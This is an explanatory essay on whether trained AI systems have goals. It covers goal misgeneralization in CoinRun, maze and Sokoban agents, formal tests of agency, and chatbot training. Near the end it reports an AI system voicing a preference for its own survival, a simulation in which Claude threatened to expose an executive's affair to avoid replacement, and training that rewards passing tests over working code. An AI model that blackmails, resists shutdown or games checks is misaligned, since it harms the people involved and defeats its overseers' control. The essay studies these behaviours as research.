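*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy for when the levels that reveal a wrong goal are rare. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the score it gets. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so a fault that shows up in one level in a thousand hardly affects it. Minimax-regret training tries to minimise the agent's largest regret on any level, so a single level where it misses a 10-point coin counts in full. The paper proves that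 misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately achieves minimax regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. The method still needs a level generator that can place the coin away from the wall.

### Inside a maze-solving network

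Langosco and colleagues produced the same failure in a maze game. They trained a mouse agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was later somewhere else, the agent still went to that corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a related network trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares.

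The researchers looked at about 5,000 new mazes with a junction where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. They could predict which way it would go with 82 per cent accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the junction. The straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even after they allowed for the length of the path, which suggests that the agent's approach was triggered by the cheese looking close on the screen. The agent therefore seemed to have two goals in the thin sense, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

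About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, each of which roughly maps the maze. Eleven of the grids were active where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the contents of these eleven with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They could also often draw the agent to a chosen part of the maze by raising a single activation out of 32,768. They couldn't send it everywhere, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

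Mini and colleagues call these signals goal representations, but they might equally be the network's record of where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than a desire. This second reading fits the result of another of their edits, in which subtracting the cheese's contribution to the activations often made the agent behave as if the cheese weren't there.

The signals the researchers located best are for the target the designers intended. They also found a pattern for the corner, the wrong target. Adding it drew the agent there more strongly, but subtracting it didn't weaken the attraction. There is therefore weaker evidence that the network represents the wrong goal than that it represents the right one.

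### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban gives clearer evidence of internal planning. The player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the level impossible. Several studies examine a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has a memory and processes each position several times before moving, but unlike AlphaZero, it has no programmer-written search procedure or built-in model of the game.

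Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the network's activations to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. To check that the network used these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one, then added patterns to the network's activations. These patterns marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they edited. When the routes were for a box, the agent pushed it along the long one and solved the level in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded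 in 4 to 34 per cent.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Editing the plan changed the agent's action as intended 49.3 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 82.5 per cent if success meant being able to redirect the box in at least one new direction without obviously trapping it.

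The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. When researchers held it still for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Nobody had programmed the circling, which apparently gave the network time to improve its plan.

The two teams differ on whether the network compares alternatives. Bush and colleagues show cases in which it seems to form a plan, find it unworkable and change it. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but found no sign that the network assigns values to alternative plans and picks the best. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how plans change. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it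 and erase the last few steps, so another route can grow. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels that hold these routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The team found the same kind of structure in four more networks.

Here the system fairly clearly represents the goal internally. The network marks the targets, builds routes to them and acts on those routes. Training produced this method, as it did Leela's look-ahead in chess.

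### A goal or only a habit?

A sceptic can accept the Sokoban results and still say that the CoinRun agent had no goal, only a habit of moving right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, provide the best evidence for this view. They trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A policy that simply alternated at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50 per cent. They suggest that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. (Their own system formed two guesses about what had earned the reward and asked a person to choose between them. It got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels and turned back for it in that one.)

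The trained agent may have been much more skilled than the random one despite these figures, because an agent can pick up an early coin without surviving the rest of the level. How often each agent reached the end would be more informative.

In a more direct test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. This rules out the wall as the actor's goal, but it fits a habit of moving right at least as well as a goal of getting as far right as possible. The critic, by contrast, gave its highest values to scenes just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values.

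Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed behaviour by changing the value of the outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make that food unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with illness. If the rat then presses less, it was pressing for the food, but if it presses as much as before, it was pressing out of habit. Experimenters can't run this test on a CoinRun agent, because its weights stay fixed after training and it can't learn that the end of the level has become bad.

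A detour would be a better test. Researchers could train an agent on levels where it sometimes has to go left to get around a barrier, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They would then move the coin and block the way right with a barrier of an unfamiliar shape. An agent with only a habit of moving right should push against the barrier, while one with the end of the level as its goal should go back and find a way round. Without the detours in training, a failure might only show that the agent had never learned to turn back. If the agent passed, researchers could look for an internal signal that stands for the end of the level and see whether moving the signal changes the route.

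The maze agent already comes close to passing. The way to the top-right corner often leads left or down, so a habit of moving up and right would get it stuck in dead ends. Another agent from Langosco and colleagues is also hard to explain as a habit of movement. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the corner of the screen. It may only tend to approach anything that looks like a key, but it still has a thin goal, because it finds its way to keys through unfamiliar mazes.

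The way a system was trained doesn't settle whether it has goals. Researchers often associate habits with model-free reinforcement learning, in which the system has no explicit model of its surroundings, and goal-directed behaviour with model-based reinforcement learning. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, argue from evidence about the brain that this pairing needs revision. The Sokoban network also conflicts with it, since model-free training produced a system that plans. Researchers therefore have to examine each system, and they don't yet agree on how. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They propose combining behavioural tests with analysis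 of internal representations, and try this on a language model moving through a grid.

On present evidence, the CoinRun agent is a borderline case, and the maze and key-collecting agents have thin goals that nobody gave them. Those goals count against Elena Popa's claim that a machine's own goals are only sub-goals of human ones. Collecting keys served the designers' purpose while keys were scarce, but the agent kept collecting them even when more keys no longer helped.

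### Butlin's argument from history

Patrick Butlin's case for agency in *Machine learning, functions and goals* doesn't depend on how the detour test would turn out. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts if it has learned to respond to an internal state partly because that state indicates something in its surroundings, as when a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Butlin objects that an image classifier meets this condition, although it only labels pictures. To exclude it, he also requires that the learning take account of how outputs affect later inputs, which he calls sensitivity to instrumental value. CoinRun training meets this requirement when it reinforces a jump over a pit because the jump helps the agent reach the coin much further on.

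Butlin then compares learning with natural selection. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart is for pumping blood, and one that stops has failed by that standard. Reward similarly preserves behaviour because of its effects. Those effects depend on how the whole system interacts with its surroundings over many steps, so Butlin thinks the resulting standard applies to the whole system. He calls that standard a goal.

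A system's goal in this sense depends on its history, so a trained agent keeps its goal after its weights stop changing. A homing missile and a robot programmed to run through one particular maze have no such goal, because neither ever learned. A network trained to copy a reinforcement-learning agent's moves has none either, even if the two behave identically.

The CoinRun agent can have a goal in Butlin's sense even if it moves right purely from habit, because he says he isn't describing the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. But that goal seems to be reward, which in CoinRun came only from the coin. On this account, the agent fails at its own goal when it runs past the coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues describe it as succeeding at a different one. Both descriptions can be correct, because Butlin is explaining what training selected the behaviour for, and Langosco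 and colleagues are describing where the agent now goes. Their description is more useful for predicting what the agent will do, and it applies equally to the copy, which would run past the coin just as reliably.

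## Formal tests that separate agents from devices

On Butlin's account, a system's goal depends on how it was trained. Three other proposals base goals on what the system does, or would do, using procedures that anyone could in principle apply to any system. DeepMind researchers worked on all three, which build on Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with goals if doing so helps us predict it.

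A small T-shaped maze, marked out on a grid of squares, is enough to compare agents with devices. A mouse enters at the foot of the T, walks up to the junction and turns left or right. One arm contains cheese, which the mouse can smell from the junction. A wheeled machine runs the same maze and always turns right. Each makes ten runs, five with the cheese in the left arm and five with it in the right. The mouse gets the cheese every time, and the machine gets it five times.

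### Two explanations of the same turns

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent usually picks the best action for some goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent) = G / (G + D)

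G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is the probability of that behaviour if the system is a device.

Suppose first that the mouse is an agent with the goal of reaching the cheese, and that it turns the wrong way with probability ε. Ten correct turns then have probability (1 − ε)¹⁰. Nobody knows ε, so the method averages this probability over every value of ε from 0 to 1, which gives G = 1/11.

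Now suppose the mouse is a device with two separate habits, one for cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right. Each habit is an unknown probability of turning right. The average probability of five identical turns is 1/6, and this has to happen for both habits, so D = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36), or 77 per cent.

The machine also makes five identical turns in each situation, so D is again 1/36. But only five of its ten turns are right for a cheese-seeker. The average of (1 − ε)⁵ε⁵ is therefore 1/2,772, and the probability that the machine is an agent is 1.3 per cent.

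The goal explains the mouse's behaviour better than the pair of habits does because it needs only one unknown number instead of two. The gap widens with more evidence, and after 100 perfect runs the probability that the mouse is an agent would be 96 per cent.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a larger grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times more probable for an agent than for a device. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it turned at every wall, a simple rule for turning predicted its path better than a goal of avoiding walls did. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another looked like a device until the researchers allowed for agents that occasionally change goals.

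The method uses only a system's observed behaviour, so an accident can look like a purpose. If the cheese had been in the right arm all ten times, the mouse and the machine would have made the same ten turns. G and D would both be 1/11, and the method would give each a 50 per cent chance of being an agent. CoinRun's training levels had the same flaw because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

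### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, relies on experiments instead. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper's own example is a mouse on ice, which fits the T-maze with small changes. The mouse can no longer smell the cheese, which is in the right arm with probability q = 0.9. The junction is icy, so the mouse ends up in the arm it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips into the other one. It can learn from earlier runs. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

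pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance of success is 30 per cent. The experimenters then make the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25. Now choosing right succeeds 30 per cent of the time and choosing left 70 per cent. After enough runs to notice the change, the mouse switches to choosing left, while the machine keeps choosing right. By this definition, only the mouse is an agent.

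To find out what the mouse is adapting for, the experimenters can also start handing out cheese at random, whichever arm the mouse is in. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Generally, something counts as a goal if the system still adapts to changes in it after the experimenters have disconnected it from everything it affects.

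Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal under demanding assumptions, including that experimenters can alter every part of the situation and that agents respond optimally to each change. One assumption also rules out some realistic cases. For example, if a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

The definition can still correct mistakes in reasoning about real systems. In an earlier paper, Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other colleagues suggested rewarding a content recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model usually learns from past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so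 would the recommendations the system learned to make. The recommender could therefore still steer opinions in a goal-directed way.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives each system a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict the system's behavior by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

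Take the original maze, without ice, and give the cheese a value of 1 and missing it a value of −1. The prediction is that the mouse turns towards the cheese with probability

P = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. If β is 0, the mouse might as well toss a coin, and if β is large it almost never misses. For any given success rate, this formula describes the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it assumes nothing else about the mouse ("entropy" is a measure of randomness). The score is the average, over all the turns, of

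ln(probability predicted for the turn it made) − ln(1/2)

using whichever β makes the average highest. A random guess gives each turn a probability of 1/2, and ln(1/2) is −0.69.

If a mouse turns towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, which makes P equal to 0.8. The average of the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. The mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. The machine scores 0, because assuming its goal is the cheese predicts its turns no better than a coin toss.

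A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, since a negative β predicts it perfectly. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal without being blown off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 16.8 when it was any of three squares, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. (The scores are this high because they add up over many moves.)

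MEG can't always distinguish an end from a means. If the mouse's position completely determines whether it gets the cheese, the mouse scores at least as high for reaching the right position as for getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove this in general. Handing out cheese at random, as in the previous test, could separate the two goals.

### Thermostats and missiles

The three tests give different results for a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case between agent and device, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature", and neither predicts the thermostat's behavior much better than the other.

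If we add a rule that lets a device have the single habit of turning towards the smell of cheese, with one unknown error rate, D rises to 1/11 and the mouse's probability of being an agent falls from 77 to 50 per cent. It falls only because we have thought of a better mechanical explanation for the same behaviour. For the same reason, an opaque system looks more like an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that suggests moves in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Even without look-ahead search, it is much easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its weights. They accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows.

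A thermostat gets a high MEG score. If the room is too cold half the time and the thermostat turns the heating on exactly then, it scores 0.69 per decision for keeping the temperature right. The perfect mouse gets the same score, which makes sense because MEG measures only thin goals.

*Discovering Agents* does not classify a thermostat by itself as an agent, because the thermostat would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

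A homing missile gives similar results. Its steering law is short, so it is probably near the knife edge, and it would score highly on MEG for getting close to its target. If someone reversed its fin controls, an ordinary missile would steer away from the target and keep doing so. It is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition unless we count its engineers as part of the system. (A missile that could measure how its fins were responding, and correct for the fault, would pass this particular test alone.)

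This supports Milton Mueller's view of missiles, since the ability to adapt to such a change comes from people. His view fits trained systems less well. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy whose weights no longer change is usually not an agent, but that the training process is. In CoinRun, people only had to move the coin in a few training levels for the training program to produce a policy that behaved differently.

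### A table that imitates an agent

A system can also behave like an agent by following an enormous list of rules. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace imagines a household robot built from rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough of these, it might tidy a house reliably without working out how to do it. Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about.

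The AI researcher Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe programs in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One chooses moves by minimax, the look-ahead procedure that Samuel's checkers program used. The other looks up each position in a table that lists the right move. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly because it reads the rules before each move, but the table program keeps making lines of three and loses.

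MEG would give both programs the same score under the old rules, because it depends only on behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably count both as agents, since "it tries to win" is much shorter than thousands of table entries. Only the test in *Discovering Agents* separates them, because it involves changing what the moves achieve. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested that creating the table still involved a goal. Shah agreed, but replied that the goal doesn't have to be inside the system.

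A lookup table is plausible only when there are few situations to cover. A robot with 100 on-off sensors has more than 10³⁰ possible readings, far too many to list. If a system copes well with a wide range of situations that neither its makers nor its training covered, it must be using something more compact than a table, though that could still be a set of flexible habits.

Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing systems closer to her list of reflexes than to planners. Leela's chess network looks ahead and the Sokoban networks build routes, which is evidence against her guess as a general claim. Her warning about prediction is still useful, because a system made of reflexes may pursue an outcome effectively in familiar conditions but not pursue it at all in unfamiliar ones.

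### If any goal is allowed

If we can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, we can find one to fit any behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the example of a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees, which we could describe as having that goal. They add that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Even random behaviour is optimal for a goal under which every outcome is equally good.

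All the tests need to restrict which goals count, because otherwise a goal can be invented to fit the behaviour. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. For more general use, they suggest giving each goal a starting probability that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. A goal that takes 10 bits would start at 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits at about one in a million, so an elaborate goal would need a lot of evidence in its favour. MacDermott and colleagues consider only goals about the results of a system's actions, not about the actions themselves. Otherwise, any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation would get the highest score, whatever it did. For the same reason, they say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

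Shah thinks "human well-being" should count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he admits he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. He wants a goal to predict behaviour in new circumstances. This is a good practical restriction, because a goal invented to fit past behaviour usually fails to do so.

The machine in the maze, for example, scores 0 for reaching the cheese but 0.69 for ending up in the right arm, a goal that is neither complicated nor absurd. We can test whether it has that goal by adding a second entrance on the far side of the junction and starting half the runs there. The machine still turns right, which from that side leads into the left arm, so it ends up in each arm half the time and its score for reaching the right arm falls to 0. A machine with the right arm as its goal would turn left from the new entrance. Psychologists have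 used cross-shaped mazes in this way since the 1940s to find out whether a rat has learned to go to a place or to make a particular turn.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that better restrictions can make the measurement objective. A mouse that goes to cheese might be after that particular piece, any cheese or any food. Replacing cheddar with cream cheese would rule out some of these goals, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. In a maze with no cheese, all behaviour serves the goal of getting cheese equally well, so MEG gives every mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard say a mouse with that score could still be looking for cheese.

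MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this point. They say that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a chosen set of outcomes provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. We can also reasonably leave some questions about a goal open. For example, we can predict that the mouse will go to the cheddar without knowing whether it would accept cream cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside systems, because a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't steer towards anything. The researchers who edited plans in Sokoban networks had an easier job, since they looked at the activations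 of one network while it was working.

### Where the system ends

Abel and colleagues argue that we can measure agency only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices about where a system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the system causing its own actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what they are doing with it. A policy with fixed weights adapts if that only requires responding differently to different inputs, but not if it requires the response to the same input to change over time.

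Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables they include. If they recorded the mouse's position but not the cheese, their procedure would label the position as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the procedure for requiring someone to label certain variables as the mechanisms behind others. It can find an agent in a situation with those labels but not in the same situation without them.

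Even if agency depends on a frame of reference, claims about it aren't arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and it is a fact both that a passenger is sitting still relative to a train and that she is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. But physics has an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, while Abel and colleagues have only a philosophical argument so far and leave the mathematics to future work. They also haven't established how to choose a frame, although they suggest that Dennett's standard of usefulness could become a rule for doing so.

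For many practical questions, it is fairly clear what to count as the system. A pilot trying to escape a missile should treat the missile as the whole system, since its designers can't change it in flight. A court deciding who is responsible for the missile should include the designers and whoever launched it. Mueller is usually discussing responsibility, while people who worry about what a system will do are usually discussing the machine alone, so they can give different answers about the same missile without contradicting each other.

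### Apparent goals and stored goals

The 2026 paper *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes examining a system's mechanisms as well as its behaviour. It recommends tests that intervene on the system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". Its framework covers systems ranging from simple physical ones to organisms, language models and robots.

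The basic idea is easy to apply to simple machines. A thermostat's dial stores its target temperature, and turning the dial makes the thermostat bring the room to the new temperature. A missile guided by satellite navigation stores the coordinates of its target, so changing them sends it somewhere else. A basic heat-seeking missile has only a sensor and a steering law, with no stored destination to change. In tic-tac-toe, we can make the minimax program try to lose by changing the line that defines a win, but we would have to rewrite a large share of the table's entries to get the same result.

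This test gives different results from the one in *Discovering Agents*. The thermostat passes this test because it stores a target, even though it couldn't adapt if its heater started cooling the room. The two tests measure different abilities, and neither requires the system to want anything.

Even when researchers find a stored target, its meaning can depend on the system's surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its internal signal represents only yellowness, and following that signal leads to cheese only while nothing else in the maze is yellow. Someone who studied the signal without knowing the maze could not tell that the mouse had learned it by finding cheese.

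It is sensible to combine experiments on behaviour with a search for stored goals, as Arghal and colleagues do with a language model in a grid. They test whether the model behaves the same when they change the layout without changing the task's difficulty. They also look in its activations for information about the grid and the moves it plans to make. Before these tests, they check that the model can do the task, because a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same problem by comparing a model's performance with the best its abilities would allow.

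## Chatbots: whether a text predictor has goals

A chatbot receives text and outputs more text, one token at a time. Developers first train it only to predict the next token, and it is hard to see how that stage alone could produce a goal. The later stages of training have more in common with how CoinRun's agents learned.

### How developers make a chatbot

Training starts with a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model processes a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates the error for that token:

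loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the passage says that the capital of France is Paris, and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. If the probability eventually reaches 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says that such models learn their own strategies for solving problems.

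While a model is learning to predict text, it can't influence the text it learns from. If the next word is "Paris" and the model predicts "Lyon", the program records the error and continues with "Paris". The model therefore gets no practice at influencing anything, and by Patrick Butlin's test it is no more an agent than an image classifier. It can still learn to prepare for later predictions, because what it computes at one token is available when it predicts later ones. Training therefore also adjusts the earlier computation to improve the later predictions.

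The result is a base model, which may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two simple steps that turn a base model into a chatbot. Software alternates the user's text with the model's and puts a hidden script before the conversation. The script describes a helpful assistant, gives sample dialogue and marks where each speaker's part begins, so the most likely continuation is a helpful reply.

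Commercial developers then train the model on preferred answers. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A common method is to train a second model to give each answer a score r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Because the score is for the whole answer, an early token now gets credit for the text it leads to. The model also takes its own earlier tokens as input. This stage of training is therefore the first to meet the condition Butlin set for agency.

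Many developers also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. Suppose a model solves a problem in four of 16 attempts. If each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, regardless of the steps taken, the average reward is 0.25. One method then makes the tokens in each right attempt more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the tokens in each wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to 0.25.

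Both kinds of reward are ambiguous in the same way as the coin at the end of the level. An answer that merely pleases people may score as well as one that helps them, and a program that only passes the tests may score as well as one that works. Training could therefore produce a policy that aims at approval or at passing the check, rather than at what the developers wanted. A user can also give the model a goal much later and more simply, by typing "write me a rhyming couplet". This changes no weights, and the goal goes away when the conversation ends.

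### A character, a technology or an agent

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot plays a character, and that any goals belong to that character. If the hidden prompt describes a patient, well-informed assistant, the model continues the text as such an assistant would. If a user starts a story about a machine that fears being switched off, the model continues that story, because its training text contains many like it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Shanahan and colleagues think this is just what a threatened character would say, and that nothing behind the character wants to survive.

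Their best illustration is the game of 20 questions. A person playing it picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot, they say, picks nothing and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. They suggest that a chatbot likewise keeps a range of possible characters open, which the conversation gradually narrows.

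Shanahan and colleagues set out to describe a base model, and their picture of one is convincing. They say it is unclear how far the picture holds after reinforcement learning, and mention an experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some training on human preferences made models express a stronger desire for self-preservation. The picture counts against thick goals much more than thin ones. If training makes a model play the same character in nearly every conversation, we can predict what it will do from the character's goals, whoever they belong to. Shanahan and colleagues largely accept this. They say that someone who had sent real money to a real bank account would take little comfort in knowing that the chatbot was only playing a part.

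The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans object more firmly to calling large models agents. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they argue that these models are a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but people don't think of it as having goals.

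The comparison fits the first stage of training very well, since a base model is roughly a summary of what people have written. It fits the later stages less well, because developers use rewards to train the model to solve maths problems, and print has no equivalent. A cultural technology can also have a goal in the thin sense. After a bad harvest, rising prices draw in grain from elsewhere until supply and demand balance again. This is arguably a correction towards an end state, even if no trader is aiming at it. So even if Farrell and colleagues are right about what chatbots are for, a particular chatbot could still steer towards an end state.

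In 2025, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman came closer to calling chatbots agents. They start from interpretationism, the family of theories that includes Dennett's intentional stance. On these theories, a system has a desire if the best way to make sense of its behaviour involves attributing that desire to it. A chatbot may therefore have desires even if nothing in its workings resembles a human desire.

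In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) treats successful prediction only as evidence that a system really has beliefs and desires, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. On these definitions, he thinks we have good reason to regard many AI systems as agents. They would also have free will if they had alternatives to choose from and if their beliefs and desires, rather than only lower-level processes, made the difference to what they did. List doesn't claim that any current system meets all of these criteria.

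List considers the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs and only produces text that statistically fits. He replies with an argument from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that accurate beliefs about the world might well help a model predict tokens. This seems right, but it is a better argument for beliefs than for desires. Knowing where the pieces are helps a model predict the commentary on a chess game, but wanting White to win doesn't.

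List's definition of desire is also broader than the word suggests. An agent must represent a goal internally, but the goal can be simple, so a car's navigation system would meet the definition.

### Whether motives have to come from evolution

An essay published by Human Progress argues that machines lack our motives because they did not evolve as we did. Animals that tried to stay alive left more descendants than those that didn't, so natural selection favored animals that hunt, hide and resist being controlled. The essay compares AI development to the domestication of animals instead, because developers decide which systems survive and choose the cooperative and obedient ones.

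The essay mainly argues against instrumental convergence, the idea, associated with Stephen Omohundro, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. It points out that a chess program doesn't resist being unplugged when it is about to deliver checkmate, and argues that chatbots are just as indifferent to interruption. It also discusses a simulation in which Claude, playing an email assistant that a company was about to replace, threatened to expose an executive's affair. According to the essay, Claude did this because it is good at continuing stories and every detail of the scenario pointed towards blackmail.

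The argument works well against the assumption that intelligence brings a will to live, but it is much weaker as an argument that machines have no goals. Butlin compares training by reward to natural selection, since both keep whatever succeeds. The agent that hoarded keys learned to do so in training, without any evolutionary need for them. Models could also pick up motives from human writing. The essay concedes that they absorb the lying and manipulation in their training text, and it advises against giving today's software agents free access to anyone's email or bank account.

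Its remedy is to give AI systems only conditional goals, and perhaps to set the reward to zero whenever a system resists shutdown. That is sensible, but it assumes that a system learns the goal its reward describes. In CoinRun, the reward described the goal perfectly, and the system still learned a different one. A penalty for resisting shutdown can also shape a model's behaviour only if the model sometimes resists during training and the training program detects it.

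### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Experiments on the inner workings of language models offer better evidence than any of these arguments. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought, and so would choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

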